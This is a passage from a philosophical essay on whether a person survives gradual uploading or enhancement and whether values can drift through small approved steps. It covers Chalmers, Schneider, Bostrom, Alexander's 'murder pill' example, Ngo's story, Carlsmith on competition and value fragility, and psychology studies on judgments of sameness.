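How much this damages Moravec's case depends on why awareness would fade. Penrose believes that conscious thought involves physical processes that no present kind of computer could carry out. If he is right, the program should at some depth fail to match the tissue, and the screen might show the mismatch. The philosopher John Searle, whose position Penrose also describes, held that a computer could simulate everything the brain does and still not be conscious. If Searle is right, the outputs would match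 at every layer, the patient would keep saying she felt fine, and the button would never reveal a fault. Moravec's test is a good check of the simulation's accuracy, but it cannot distinguish a conscious simulation from an unconscious one.

If the patient does survive, Moravec expects her to start altering herself almost at once. She could think a thousand times faster, so she would first have to delay boredom and then enlarge her short-term memory. Her long-term memory would have to grow too, because each month would feel like a century. She could copy herself, pool memories with the copies and with other people, and exchange her own skills for better ones. In the long run she would remember mostly other people's experiences, and Moravec says that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. He had asked for a process without loss of personal identity, but his patient ends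 up dispersed among other minds. Most of the danger to her comes after the surgery, from changes she makes on purpose.

### Chalmers: one per cent a month

The philosopher David Chalmers based an explicit argument on this kind of operation in a 2010 paper on the singularity, part of which he published separately as *Mind Uploading* (2014). In his version, tiny devices each attach to a neuron, learn to simulate it, and then replace it. Nobody can yet do this to a human brain, so he asks only what would follow if someone could.

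Chalmers first asks whether the patient would stay conscious. Each new part does exactly what the old part did, so she behaves and speaks as before. Her consciousness might disappear at a single replacement, fade over many, or stay. If it disappeared suddenly, surgeons could divide the crucial part into ten smaller ones and replace those in turn, then divide again, until all her experience depended on one neuron or less. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever. Chalmers finds both ideas very hard to believe and concludes that she would stay conscious. Someone who agrees with Searle can still reject this conclusion, but has to accept that a person whose mind seems to work perfectly could be badly wrong about her own experience.

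This does not yet settle who she is. Exact twins could have the same kinds of conscious states and would still be two people. Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument about identity, with a patient named Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that function in the same way, so after 100 months no brain tissue remains. If Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation and Daveₙ is the system after *n* months, the argument runs as follows:

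1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true for every *n*, then Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

Anyone who thinks that Dave does not survive has to deny one of the premises. Denying the first outright means that replacing some 1 per cent of his brain kills him. Since the surgeons could work with smaller and smaller parts, it also means that replacing a single neuron can kill, in which case the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without their knowledge. The second premise follows from the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic can reject it only by giving up strict identity and speaking of degrees of survival. Dave might survive each month to a very high degree but all hundred months to a low one, just as each photograph in a long series can look much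 like the next while the first looks nothing like the last. Chalmers replies that he sees no reason to think that Dave is slowly dying rather than existing throughout. He adds that if slow replacement does kill people by degrees, the everyday exchange of matter in our brains may be doing the same to us.

Chalmers strengthens the case by keeping Dave awake. Replacing one neuron would not interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next, so it would be continuous throughout, forming a single stream. Chalmers argues that the original person survives if there is a single stream. This last step is less secure than the others, because surgeons could in principle keep a patient awake while they turned her into Greta Garbo, and the original patient might not survive that.

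The opposing argument starts with a scan that leaves the brain intact. Afterward there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally thinks he is Dave, with a right to Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy.

1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
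3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

This time the optimist about uploading has to deny a premise. He can deny the second by saying that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he does not. Whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happened to someone else. If the optimist denies the first premise, DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave, and therefore the same person, even though they may be thinking quite different things. Chalmers considers Parfit's treatment of the divided brain the optimist's best reply. On that view, Dave survives as both without being identical to either, and survival in this sense is what matters, though it is still hard to say which of them should keep Dave's property.

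So far the two arguments are compatible, because one is about gradual replacement and the other about scanning. Chalmers brings them into conflict by speeding up the gradual process. If Dave survives when it takes years, he should survive when it takes hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should differ in principle. A critic who accepts gradual uploading but rejects copying has to resist that last step, and can reply that the intermediate stages preserve the person's identity. Similarly, we say that a ship is still the same ship after years of repairs have replaced its planks, but that one built from scratch to the same plan is a new ship. Chalmers regards this as the pessimist's best reply, though he suspects that the question about ships is partly about words and the question about survival is not.

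Transhumanists who trust gradual change but distrust copying need this position. Its weakness is that replacement at some speed must kill the patient, even though a slightly slower replacement would not. This is the heap puzzle again, with seconds in place of grains. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that a person survives gradual uploading and says he would be happy to choose it.

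Philosophers disagree about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey asked about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, though not about uploading. Overall, 38 per cent called teleportation survival and 31 per cent called it death. Among supporters of a psychological view, 67 per cent called it survival and 22 per cent death, while among supporters of a biological view, 12 per cent called it survival and 70 per cent death.

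Chalmers predicts that seeing uploading in practice would persuade most people that a person survives it, even if arguments had not. Their uploaded friends would say that everything seemed the same, and the belief that the procedure had killed these friends would come to seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right about what people would believe. But Parfit's point about the patient who loses half his cells applies here too, because the friends would say this whether or not they had survived.

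### What the small steps leave unsettled

Dave's hundred operations have the same form as the surgeon's switches, which end with a patient who has Napoleon's mind. A defender of Chalmers can reply that each switch alters the patient's mind a little, so the changes add up, whereas the silicon parts leave Dave's mind as it was. Dave₁₀₀ has all of Dave's memories, intentions and traits. But anyone who thinks these make the person could have compared Dave with Dave₁₀₀ directly and ignored the stages in between. And anyone who thinks the living brain makes the person will say that changes have added up here too, because half the brain is gone after fifty months. The chain of small steps is therefore a weaker argument than it looks, and people may mostly learn from it which view they already held.

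The heap puzzle causes more trouble when the replacements are supposed to improve the patient's mind. Chalmers says that if surgeons overhauled his cognitive system one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between each stage and the one before, it would be reasonable to hold that he survived. This condition compares only neighbouring stages. A man who was turned into Napoleon by flipping one switch a year would meet it, even at the early step where he stops minding the sight of people being killed. Chalmers could exclude this case by requiring that enough of the original remain at the end, but then making the change slowly would not help.

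Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, which existed before it could think and may outlive its ability to think, so they do not think that minds settle the question. On this view, Moravec's patient dies when the body on the table goes into spasms, however slowly the surgeon worked beforehand. An organism can survive with artificial parts, as people with hip replacements do. Animalists can therefore accept implants and perhaps a good deal of artificial brain tissue, but they object to the stage at which nothing living remains.

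The usual reply to animalism is that we expect to go where our minds go. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, most people would probably say that she had gone with it, though psychologists have since found that judgments about who is still the same person depend on more than memory. Chalmers also meant his comparison with the everyday exchange of matter as a reply. Animalists can answer that an organism replaces its own molecules by eating and building tissue, which is a large part of being alive, and that a surgeon installing silicon is doing something different. The everyday exchange therefore shows that a person can survive the loss of particular atoms, but not that she can survive the loss of her metabolism.

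In *Future Minds*, Susan Schneider (2008) criticises the transhumanists' theory of what a person is. She imagines a technophile who gets an internet connection in his retina in 2025, then extra circuits for working memory, then treatments to prolong his life. By 2060 many small enhancements have made him posthuman. By 2600 he differs from a superintelligent AI only in having once been an ordinary human. If he has lost a property along the way that he could not exist without, he no longer exists, and the sharper mind and fitter body belong to someone else.

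Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, a view Schneider considers typical of transhumanists. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts for hours or years while the molecules change every millisecond. In cognitive science terms, the pattern is the algorithm the brain computes, including its senses, memories, attention and reasoning. Schneider doubts that preserving this pattern is enough to preserve the person. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, uses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but then hears the doctor tell him he can come out of the scanner. The android gets his pattern and his possessions, and Jake goes to a colony on the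 moon to die. Both have the pattern but only one can be Jake, so having the pattern is not enough to make someone Jake.

Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time, which the man on the moon meets and the android does not. She says this would rule out surviving any kind of uploading, but that seems too quick. If silicon parts replaced Dave's neurons in place, something in his skull would follow a continuous path throughout. The path is much less clear in another version Chalmers allows, where the new parts run on a separate computer and exchange signals with the brain by radio. Someone who agrees with Parfit would reply that Jake does survive in the android, in the only sense worth caring about. Jake's horror in the scanner suggests that the original would find this hard to believe.

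Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, which can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing. Chalmers does too, so Goldwater considers his argument unsound. This objection seems strongest against sending a mind from one place to another, and replacing the parts of one continuing thing need not involve that.

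Patternism has another difficulty even if nobody makes a copy, because enhancement changes the pattern. If every detail of the pattern is essential, the technophile's first memory circuit kills him. If not, patternists have to say how much can change. Schneider asks this in *The Future of the Mind* about someone who keeps adding chips: "At what point will you even be you?"

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* draws on Parfit to argue that the motive for becoming posthuman conflicts with the view of persons behind uploading. People want to live a posthuman life themselves, which makes sense only if personal survival matters in the way common sense supposes. They think uploading would let them do so because they regard a person as a pattern, but on that view survival does not matter in that way. A transhumanist could respond by caring about close psychological connection instead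 of identity. But then she has less reason to care about a future being the less it resembles her, and a mind a thousand times faster, filled with other people's memories, would not resemble her much.

### Bostrom's conditions and the genetic route

Bostrom's seven conditions for remaining the same person are more demanding than Chalmers's test. They include gradual change, free choice at each step, and keeping one's memories and basic desires. Several depend on how the person at the end compares with the person at the start. Someone turned into Napoleon one switch at a time would change gradually but would lose their own memories and desires. Moravec's patient would choose every alteration herself and would still fail the conditions, because she would end up remembering mostly other people's lives.

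Bostrom thinks that when we judge whether someone remains the same person, we should be no stricter about technological changes than about migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. He mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has different emotions and vastly greater cognitive capacities than she had as an infant, and has lost a few abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. If we define "the same person" loosely enough for the infant to survive these changes, a person could also survive becoming posthuman, provided the change was no more profound. If our definition is too strict for the infant to survive, losing one's identity in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

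This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the size of the change. It is less reassuring for adults, because an infant has no marriage, vocation or convictions to lose. Bostrom partly allows for this with another example, Mr Bloggs, who is so committed to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her most central wishes, including her wish that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him even if he survived it.

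The comparison with conversion also bears on the claim that keeping our values is what makes us survive. A convert may come to despise what she used to live for, but nobody thinks she has died. The android in *Mindscan* starts out with all of Jake Sullivan's values while Jake himself is living on the moon. Keeping one's values therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, although it may matter a good deal to whether survival is worth wanting.

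Bostrom's conditions do not fit a child whose parents selected or edited her as an embryo. She could not have freely chosen the change, because it happened before she could choose anything. She had no memories, desires or friendships to retain, no capacities to keep using, and no earlier condition from which to change gradually. At most, she can make the decision part of her life story, as other children do with the circumstances of their birth. She has lost nothing by failing to meet the conditions, because no unenhanced person ever turned into her.

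When parents choose one embryo over another, they have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. When a scientist edits an embryo, however, some animalists could say that the same organism existed, unedited, a few hours earlier. But that embryo had no mind, and Bostrom's conditions are mostly about what a person remembers, wants and chooses. Gene therapy for an adult could meet nearly all of these conditions, but the adult's children would not inherit the change.

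The genetic route leaves the parents unchanged, so they face none of the risks that Dave and Moravec's patient do, but they also have no chance of becoming posthuman themselves. Only descent and upbringing would connect them with their posthuman grandchildren.

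## 2001 to 2025: whether small, approved steps can end in lost values

A person might survive every stage of becoming posthuman and still end up working against everything she once cared about. Between 2001 and 2025, philosophers and writers on AI asked how this could happen even if she, or her family, agreed to each stage. Earlier critics mostly blamed enhancement itself, while later writers put more of the blame on taking steps one at a time and on competition among the people who take them.

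### Enhancement and the standards we judge it by

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to the genetic route in *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001. Parents have always tried to shape their children, but they do much of it by talking, and an adolescent can reject her parents' ambitions for her in a way that she can't reject genes they chose. Habermas feared that a child whose parents picked her genes to make her musical would no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought this would damage equality between people, because the child could never change places with those who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since we can presume that the future child would agree to it.

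Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that such a person would be wrong to think she had no choice about her life. She has as much choice as she would if chance had picked her genes, and more if the changes make her healthier or more capable. This is convincing for health and memory, which are useful whatever she goes on to want. It is less convincing if her parents altered her temperament so that she would accept their religion. Chance makes some children docile too, but her parents would have done it for a purpose, and her docility would make her less likely to question what they had done. Parents who used genes to pass on their values more reliably would therefore leave their daughter less chance to hold those values for reasons of her own.

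Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, accepts some enhancement but argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that it is possible to have too much. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) examines both books. Moderate enhancement raises an ability to a level within or close to what people can already reach, while radical enhancement raises it far beyond that. A genetic change that let someone run like a present-day elite athlete would be moderate. A treatment that let people far outlive Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, would be radical.

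Agar holds that some experiences and ways of living are properly valuable to human beings but might be worth nothing to another kind of being. A radically enhanced person could lose many of them and not mind, because he would judge by new standards. For example, Agar suspects that people who no longer aged would become so afraid of dying that fear would restrict their lives. He also worries that they would lose their attachment to the people and causes they love now.

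According to Blackford, Allen Buchanan argued in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that human nature does not deserve this much deference. We already judge some parts of it good and others bad, so our standard of goodness is somewhat independent of it. Nothing seems wrong with changing the bad parts if we can do so without endangering the good ones. Agar could accept this and still deny that radical enhancement would leave the good parts safe. Blackford himself answers that human values may well include impatience with human limits and need not include a wish to stay human. He considers the prediction about fear of death speculative, and points out that people also lose activities they love through ordinary ageing.

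Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement is a problem for anyone who hopes that gradual change will be safe. He measures enhancement against what humans can do now. If each generation measured it against its own abilities instead, every step could be moderate and the total change could still be radical.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul raised a more general problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach us things we could not have learned in any other way, and also change the standards by which we judge them. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire, and whose vampire friends all say that life is now wonderful and that no human could understand why. But the friends are judging by vampires' preferences. Deciding by present preferences would ignore those of the vampire this person might become, yet the person will have those new preferences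 only after choosing to change. The same difficulty would arise if we asked enhanced people whether they were glad of their enhancement.

Blackford replies that people make choices like this all the time. They become parents, soldiers and doctors knowing that their values will change, and they can do this because their present values include some openness to new ones. He draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), which describes how a person can set out to acquire values she doesn't yet have. Someone who wants to become an expert on classical music can get some idea of what she will come to care about from existing experts. Radical enhancement has no such examples, because nobody has yet undergone it. Blackford therefore compares it to a high-risk adventure, like a young American's trip around Europe to "find herself". He recommends reaching radical enhancement through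 moderate enhancement, with repeated pauses to take stock and decide what to do next.

This advice is sensible if the people taking stock are good judges. But at every pause after the first step, earlier steps will have changed them.

### The murder pill

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an example of this problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be hardly dangerous and could give the money to charity, but then he gets the same offer again.

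Suppose that Gandhi's reluctance starts at 100 points, that each pill removes one, and that at any level he is comfortable with losing at most five more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop at 95. But at 95 he is comfortable with dropping to 90, so he is willing to take a sixth pill. The limit starts to move with the first pill, which lowers it from 95 to 94, and it stays five points below his current level until he has only five points left.

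| Pills taken | Money received | Reluctance left | Lowest level he now accepts | Would the original Gandhi accept his present level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100 | 95 | Yes |
| 5 | $5 million | 95 | 90 | Yes, just |
| 6 | $6 million | 94 | 89 | No |
| 50 | $50 million | 50 | 45 | No |
| 95 | $95 million | 5 | 0 | No |

After 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill anyone. He approved of each pill when he took it, but the original Gandhi would have rejected the last 95. Much the same would happen if each pill removed 1 per cent of whatever reluctance remained. Five pills would leave about 95 per cent of the original reluctance, 69 would leave half, and 229 would leave a tenth. The decline would slow, but he would still pass the original Gandhi's limit after about five pills.

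This resembles Chalmers's argument about Dave and his silicon circuits, except that approval, unlike identity, does not carry over from one step to the next. A man can approve of becoming someone slightly different, who would then approve of a further change that the first man would have hated. So a person can give free and informed consent at every step and still reach a result that would have horrified him at the start. Gandhi meets Bostrom's condition that a person should choose each step freely and competently, but he eventually fails the condition about keeping his basic desires.

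Gandhi could avoid all this by refusing the first pill, but he would be giving up a million dollars to avoid a barely noticeable change in himself. Alexander instead suggests a fixed stopping point, which he calls a Schelling fence. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who cannot communicate settle on the same conspicuous choice. Gandhi swears to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his own oath, he gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who is to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi at 95 would like to move the fence to 90, but the friend is still following the original Gandhi's instructions. The possessions would have to be worth a lot to him, because he would happily take the next five pills for another $5 million.

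A fence can also work without threats. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. He means to stop at midnight, but then another ten minutes seems worth it, and at 12:10 it seems worth it again. He gets to bed only if he treats the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing until dawn. Gandhi at 95 can reason in the same way. He still doesn't want to be a murderer, so if he realises that the sixth pill will probably lead to the hundredth, he has a reason of his own to stop, which Gandhi at 20 may lack. A fence is therefore much more likely to hold near the beginning, where the person who reaches it still dislikes the final outcome.

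Someone merging with AI in stages could set a limit in advance on how far to go, with help from a doctor or a lawyer. This would be harder with genetic enhancement, because no one person goes through all the stages. Parents decide for their children, who grow up and decide for theirs, so the limit would have to be a law that lasted for centuries, and later generations could repeal it.

The example is exaggerated in one respect, because Gandhi's pill acts directly on a value, while most of the enhancements that transhumanists propose would act on something else. A pacifist with a better memory would presumably still be a pacifist. The worry applies mainly to changes in mood, temperament and attachment, and to artificial parts that help a person make decisions.

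### Merging by degrees: Ngo's story

*The Gentle Romance* (2025), a short story by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, follows a lonely programmer through a merger of this kind. He buys augmented-reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant switched off because he shudders at the thought of it watching him. After several months he gives in, because the separate AIs in his apps keep frustrating him. Later he pays for a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, and then buys scanners that let it read his brain. He hesitates for weeks before accepting an implant that can write memories into his mind, with safeguards that make him check each edit two or three times.

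Each step helps him. He becomes less ashamed of himself, makes friends and marries a woman named Elena. Eventually his biological brain is a small, slow part of a much larger mind, and he hands so much of its work to the rest that he feels more alive when his body is asleep. He and Elena let their bodies die in hospital while their minds carry on. Their minds later merge into one, which spends more and more of its time in a hivemind with their friends.

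Early in the story, the assistant tells the man that he will one day look back on his present self with love. He doesn't believe it, but at the end he does look back that way. This is touching but weak evidence that his values have lasted, because people can be fond of an earlier self whose opinions they have abandoned. Better evidence is that he gets the friends and the place to belong that he longed for at the start.

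It is harder to say how much of this was his own doing. The system that changed him also told him what he would want after thinking it over. Near the end, the hivemind temporarily separates so that each member can decide alone whether to leave for the stars. Alone for the first time in decades, he feels lonely and chooses without needing more time to reflect. The separation is a real check, but it comes very late, after years in the hivemind have shaped the man making the choice. Some readers have taken the story as a picture of a good future, and others as a horror story in which the hero never notices his own death.

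### Competition without a bad choice

Gandhi loses his values because the pills change him. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how the things people value could disappear even if nobody stopped valuing them. This would happen if people who cared about something else, or about nothing at all, did better in competition.

In Bostrom's first scenario, people upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers learn to separate the mind's abilities into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload then wonders why she should know arithmetic when she can buy time on a specialised arithmetic module. She might also hire a module that puts her thoughts into words, and another that examines her goals and manages her life. Each purchase saves her money. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who grow their own vegetables. They may enjoy it,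 but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. The result might be a rich and very advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom's objection is that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not that machines would have replaced biological humans.

In his second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Humour, love, games, art and friendship may have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but these may not stay useful. The most successful workers of the future might do repetitive work without a break.

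Bostrom warns that the rise in average incomes over the last two centuries should not reassure us. Incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and this depends on people having far fewer children than they could. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would line up to donate sperm, but our desires have not had time to evolve to fit modern conditions. People also need more than a decade to grow up, while an upload could copy itself almost at once, so a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that fast. Incomes would fall until copies could barely pay for their upkeep, leaving little to spare for hobbies.

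Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's cumbersome tail has. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Future employers might also have better ways to judge applicants, just as lenders already trust a bank statement more than a Rolex. Some displays are also wasteful. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people, on the north-west coast of America, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

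Beings who still value consciousness and enjoyment, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, could lose this competition in two ways. They could run out of resources and die out, or survive while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. If they start as 99 per cent of the population and grow by 1 per cent a year while their rivals grow by 2 per cent, their share falls to about 42 per cent after 500 years. After 1,000 years it is about half of 1 per cent, although their own numbers have multiplied roughly 21,000 times. In any one year, the change would be too small for most people to notice.

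Bostrom used the two scenarios to weaken the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so in the past. He did not predict that either would happen. If competition does tend toward such outcomes, he thinks the only remedy is for humanity to take control of its own evolution. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level.

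The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the question in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He begins by separating labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but in service of the parents' values. Human values could likewise go on shaping the world even if AI did every job better than people. Carlsmith asks whether those values would still be at a disadvantage. He thinks this question is also the clearest way to understand the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence even though their AIs remain obedient.

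Some harmful competition leaves everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Both therefore have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology might help them keep it. Carlsmith considers this problem easier to solve than the one that arises when one side likes the result of the competition.

Optimists often assume that good agents can copy any strategy their rivals use, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and they need to differ only in how they use them. Carlsmith's counterexample is a being with what he calls locust-like values, one that wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a new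 galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next one 1 per cent faster. A rival who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy this without destroying it. The rival couldn't make an agreement either, because the locust would gain nothing by holding back.

Good agents may also face more ordinary disadvantages. They may refuse to lie, spend resources on protecting fragile human bodies, or stop to think about whether they are making a mistake. Carlsmith also mentions that some agents may not care what their successors value, which spares them the effort of preventing value drift. This is especially troubling for anyone who relies on value continuity, because careless families or civilisations might over time overtake those that put effort into keeping their values.

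Carlsmith admits that his example is slightly unfair, because he can choose the worst possible rival and real competition may never produce it. A commenter on the published transcript put the chance that defending a region of space would be easier than attacking it at about 80 per cent, and so estimated the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at only about a fifth. An audience member pointed out that markets make firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to customers with money, who might not be conscious or anyone we would want to please. He allows that a locust world could still contain intelligence, and perhaps consciousness, if every sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious.

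He concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of restraint on competition, though the means of enforcing it frighten him. A government might have to ban the creation of certain minds, or limit reproduction and technical progress. Such a government could easily become a tyranny, or produce a world where nobody learned or tried anything new. Rules strict enough to prevent all drift in values would also prevent people from improving them.

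### How exact an heir's values must be

Even if human values survive competition, it may matter how accurately later beings inherit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality shaped it. He imagines heirs who lack one part of our values. Those without our sense of boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever, those who didn't care about contact with reality might live in pleasant simulations, and those who didn't care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

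In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith describes reasoning that could support this argument. Two slightly different goals may lead to much the same actions in familiar situations. But a very powerful agent can search a vast range of unfamiliar possibilities, and the one that best satisfies one goal may satisfy the other no better than a random outcome would. He stresses that this is not a proof, because someone would still have to explain when and why the goals diverge.

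Dropping a value can do far more damage than weighting it slightly differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that the value of a life equals the amount of friendship in it multiplied by the amount of novelty, and that an heir has ten units of effort to divide between them. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. An heir who cares only about friendship spends all ten units on it and gets 10 × 0 = 0 by our standard, even though it kept half of what we value. An heir who cares about both but favours friendship might choose 6 × 4 = 24, which is 96 per cent of the best result. Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk whom Carlsmith cites, makes the related point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to differ slightly.

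Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI, but Carlsmith points out that the general argument isn't limited to machines. Some of his friends would endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless bliss in a simulation. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Yudkowsky also argues that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals, so an AI that reflects on its values could end up almost anywhere. Carlsmith asks why that shouldn't be true of people too. Robin Hanson, an economist who compares AIs to our descendants, had asked a similar question.

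Carlsmith then applies the argument to a single life. Reading a book or falling in love may leave a person's values slightly different. If slight differences are ruinous, people can't trust even their own later selves with the future, and the only safe ruler would be "this precise person-moment". Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks the premises can be questioned in many ways, and that a great many human beings would do much better with the universe than an AI that wanted paperclips. But people who use the argument against AI while trusting their enhanced grandchildren have to explain why it doesn't apply to the grandchildren too.

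Ordinary human values probably overlap enough that heirs with different tastes would leave room for ours. Nearly everyone wants air, food, safety and company, and most people care to some extent about what others want. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today, adding billions of people with somewhat different values. If slight differences in values were disastrous in themselves, this growth would have been a catastrophe by the standards of people in 1800, but much of what they cared about still exists.

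This is a good reply for present conditions, but it applies less to beings with much greater power. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a route for several stops before heading to opposite ends of the map. We have seen human values agree on the shared stretch. Perhaps people would also agree further along if they reflected carefully, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

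The danger of gradual enhancement therefore depends on both the heirs' values and their power. Enhanced people with slightly unusual values who cared about others and shared power with many different people would be much less worrying than one person with the same values who controlled everything. Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, might stop competition from destroying what we value, but small errors in its own values would then matter far more.

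### Drift and endorsed growth

The change need not feel abrupt or kill the person. Gandhi could remember swallowing all 100 pills, and he would still recognise himself after each one. The threat is to the continuity of values over the whole series. A person can keep nearly all her values at each step and still end with hardly any of them. Even if each version of her approves of the next, versions far apart in the series may have nothing in common.

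But not every change that earlier people would have opposed is a loss. Blackford points out that our ancestors might have prevented many changes we now welcome if they had seen them coming, such as the weakening of sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. Protecting all the values of 1700 would have meant protecting slavery. People need some way to distinguish drift from changes they would endorse on reflection.

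Bostrom suggested an account of value in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), borrowing from the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, something is a value for a person if she would want to want it once she was fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. She may therefore already have values that she has never felt. If she came to feel them after becoming posthuman, she would be developing her existing values rather than moving away from them.

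In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), a possible future self writes to a present human and calls itself "a coming phase of you", comparing itself to the full moon that follows a crescent or the flower that grows from a seed. These images assume that the reader is meant to become one particular thing. Unlike a seed, which can grow into only one kind of flower, a person could become many different posthumans, and each of them might write an equally happy letter.

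Lewis's test gives clear answers in some cases. Gandhi already knows what murder is, and thinking about it more clearly would not make him want to want it. The pills change his mind without giving him a reason, so this is drift, even if he is content afterwards. A woman who takes up classical music and slowly comes to love it has grown, because the music itself changed her and she had hoped it would. Bostrom's uploads, who hand over one ability after another, may never decide that conscious experience is worthless. They lose it because keeping it takes too many resources, and nobody's reflection plays any part.

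Other cases are much harder to judge, because the test depends on what someone would want if she were fully acquainted with a posthuman life. She may be unable to become that familiar with such a life with an ordinary human brain, and a brain that made this possible might already have changed what she wants, which is Paul's problem again. Her conclusions might also depend on which experiences she had first, in which case she could endorse any of several sets of values on reflection.

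Reversible changes would help a little. Someone with an implant that affected her mood could use it for a month, switch it off for a month, and then decide whether to keep it. Her memories of the first month might influence her, but she would at least be deciding with the implant off. She could repeat this at each stage and compare the result with a record of what she had wanted before the first change. A child whose parents edited her temperament before birth could not do this.

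## 2008 to 2026: when people judge that someone is still the same person

Gandhi might feel like himself after taking all hundred pills, but his friends might think they had lost him. Since 2008 psychologists have measured such impressions, mostly by describing a change in someone and asking participants whether that person is still the same. The results are relevant to the psychological claim that keeping our values makes a change feel gradual.

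### Conscience, memory and intelligence

In 1848 an iron rod shot through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He had been mild and responsible, but he became so impulsive and foul-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online studies with American participants to find out which changes make people judge that someone is no longer the same person.

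In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has a car accident in 2049. Surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the patient is still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he could no longer tell right from wrong or feel moved by suffering.

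The first ending resembles an early stage of Dave's operations. New brain tissue hardly affected participants' judgments if Jim's mind worked as before, and none of those who read this ending mentioned the tissue when they explained their answers. But the tissue was biological and replaced only part of the brain, so they might have judged silicon differently. In the conscience ending, participants were on average only slightly inclined to say that Jim had gone, since 4 meant neutral.

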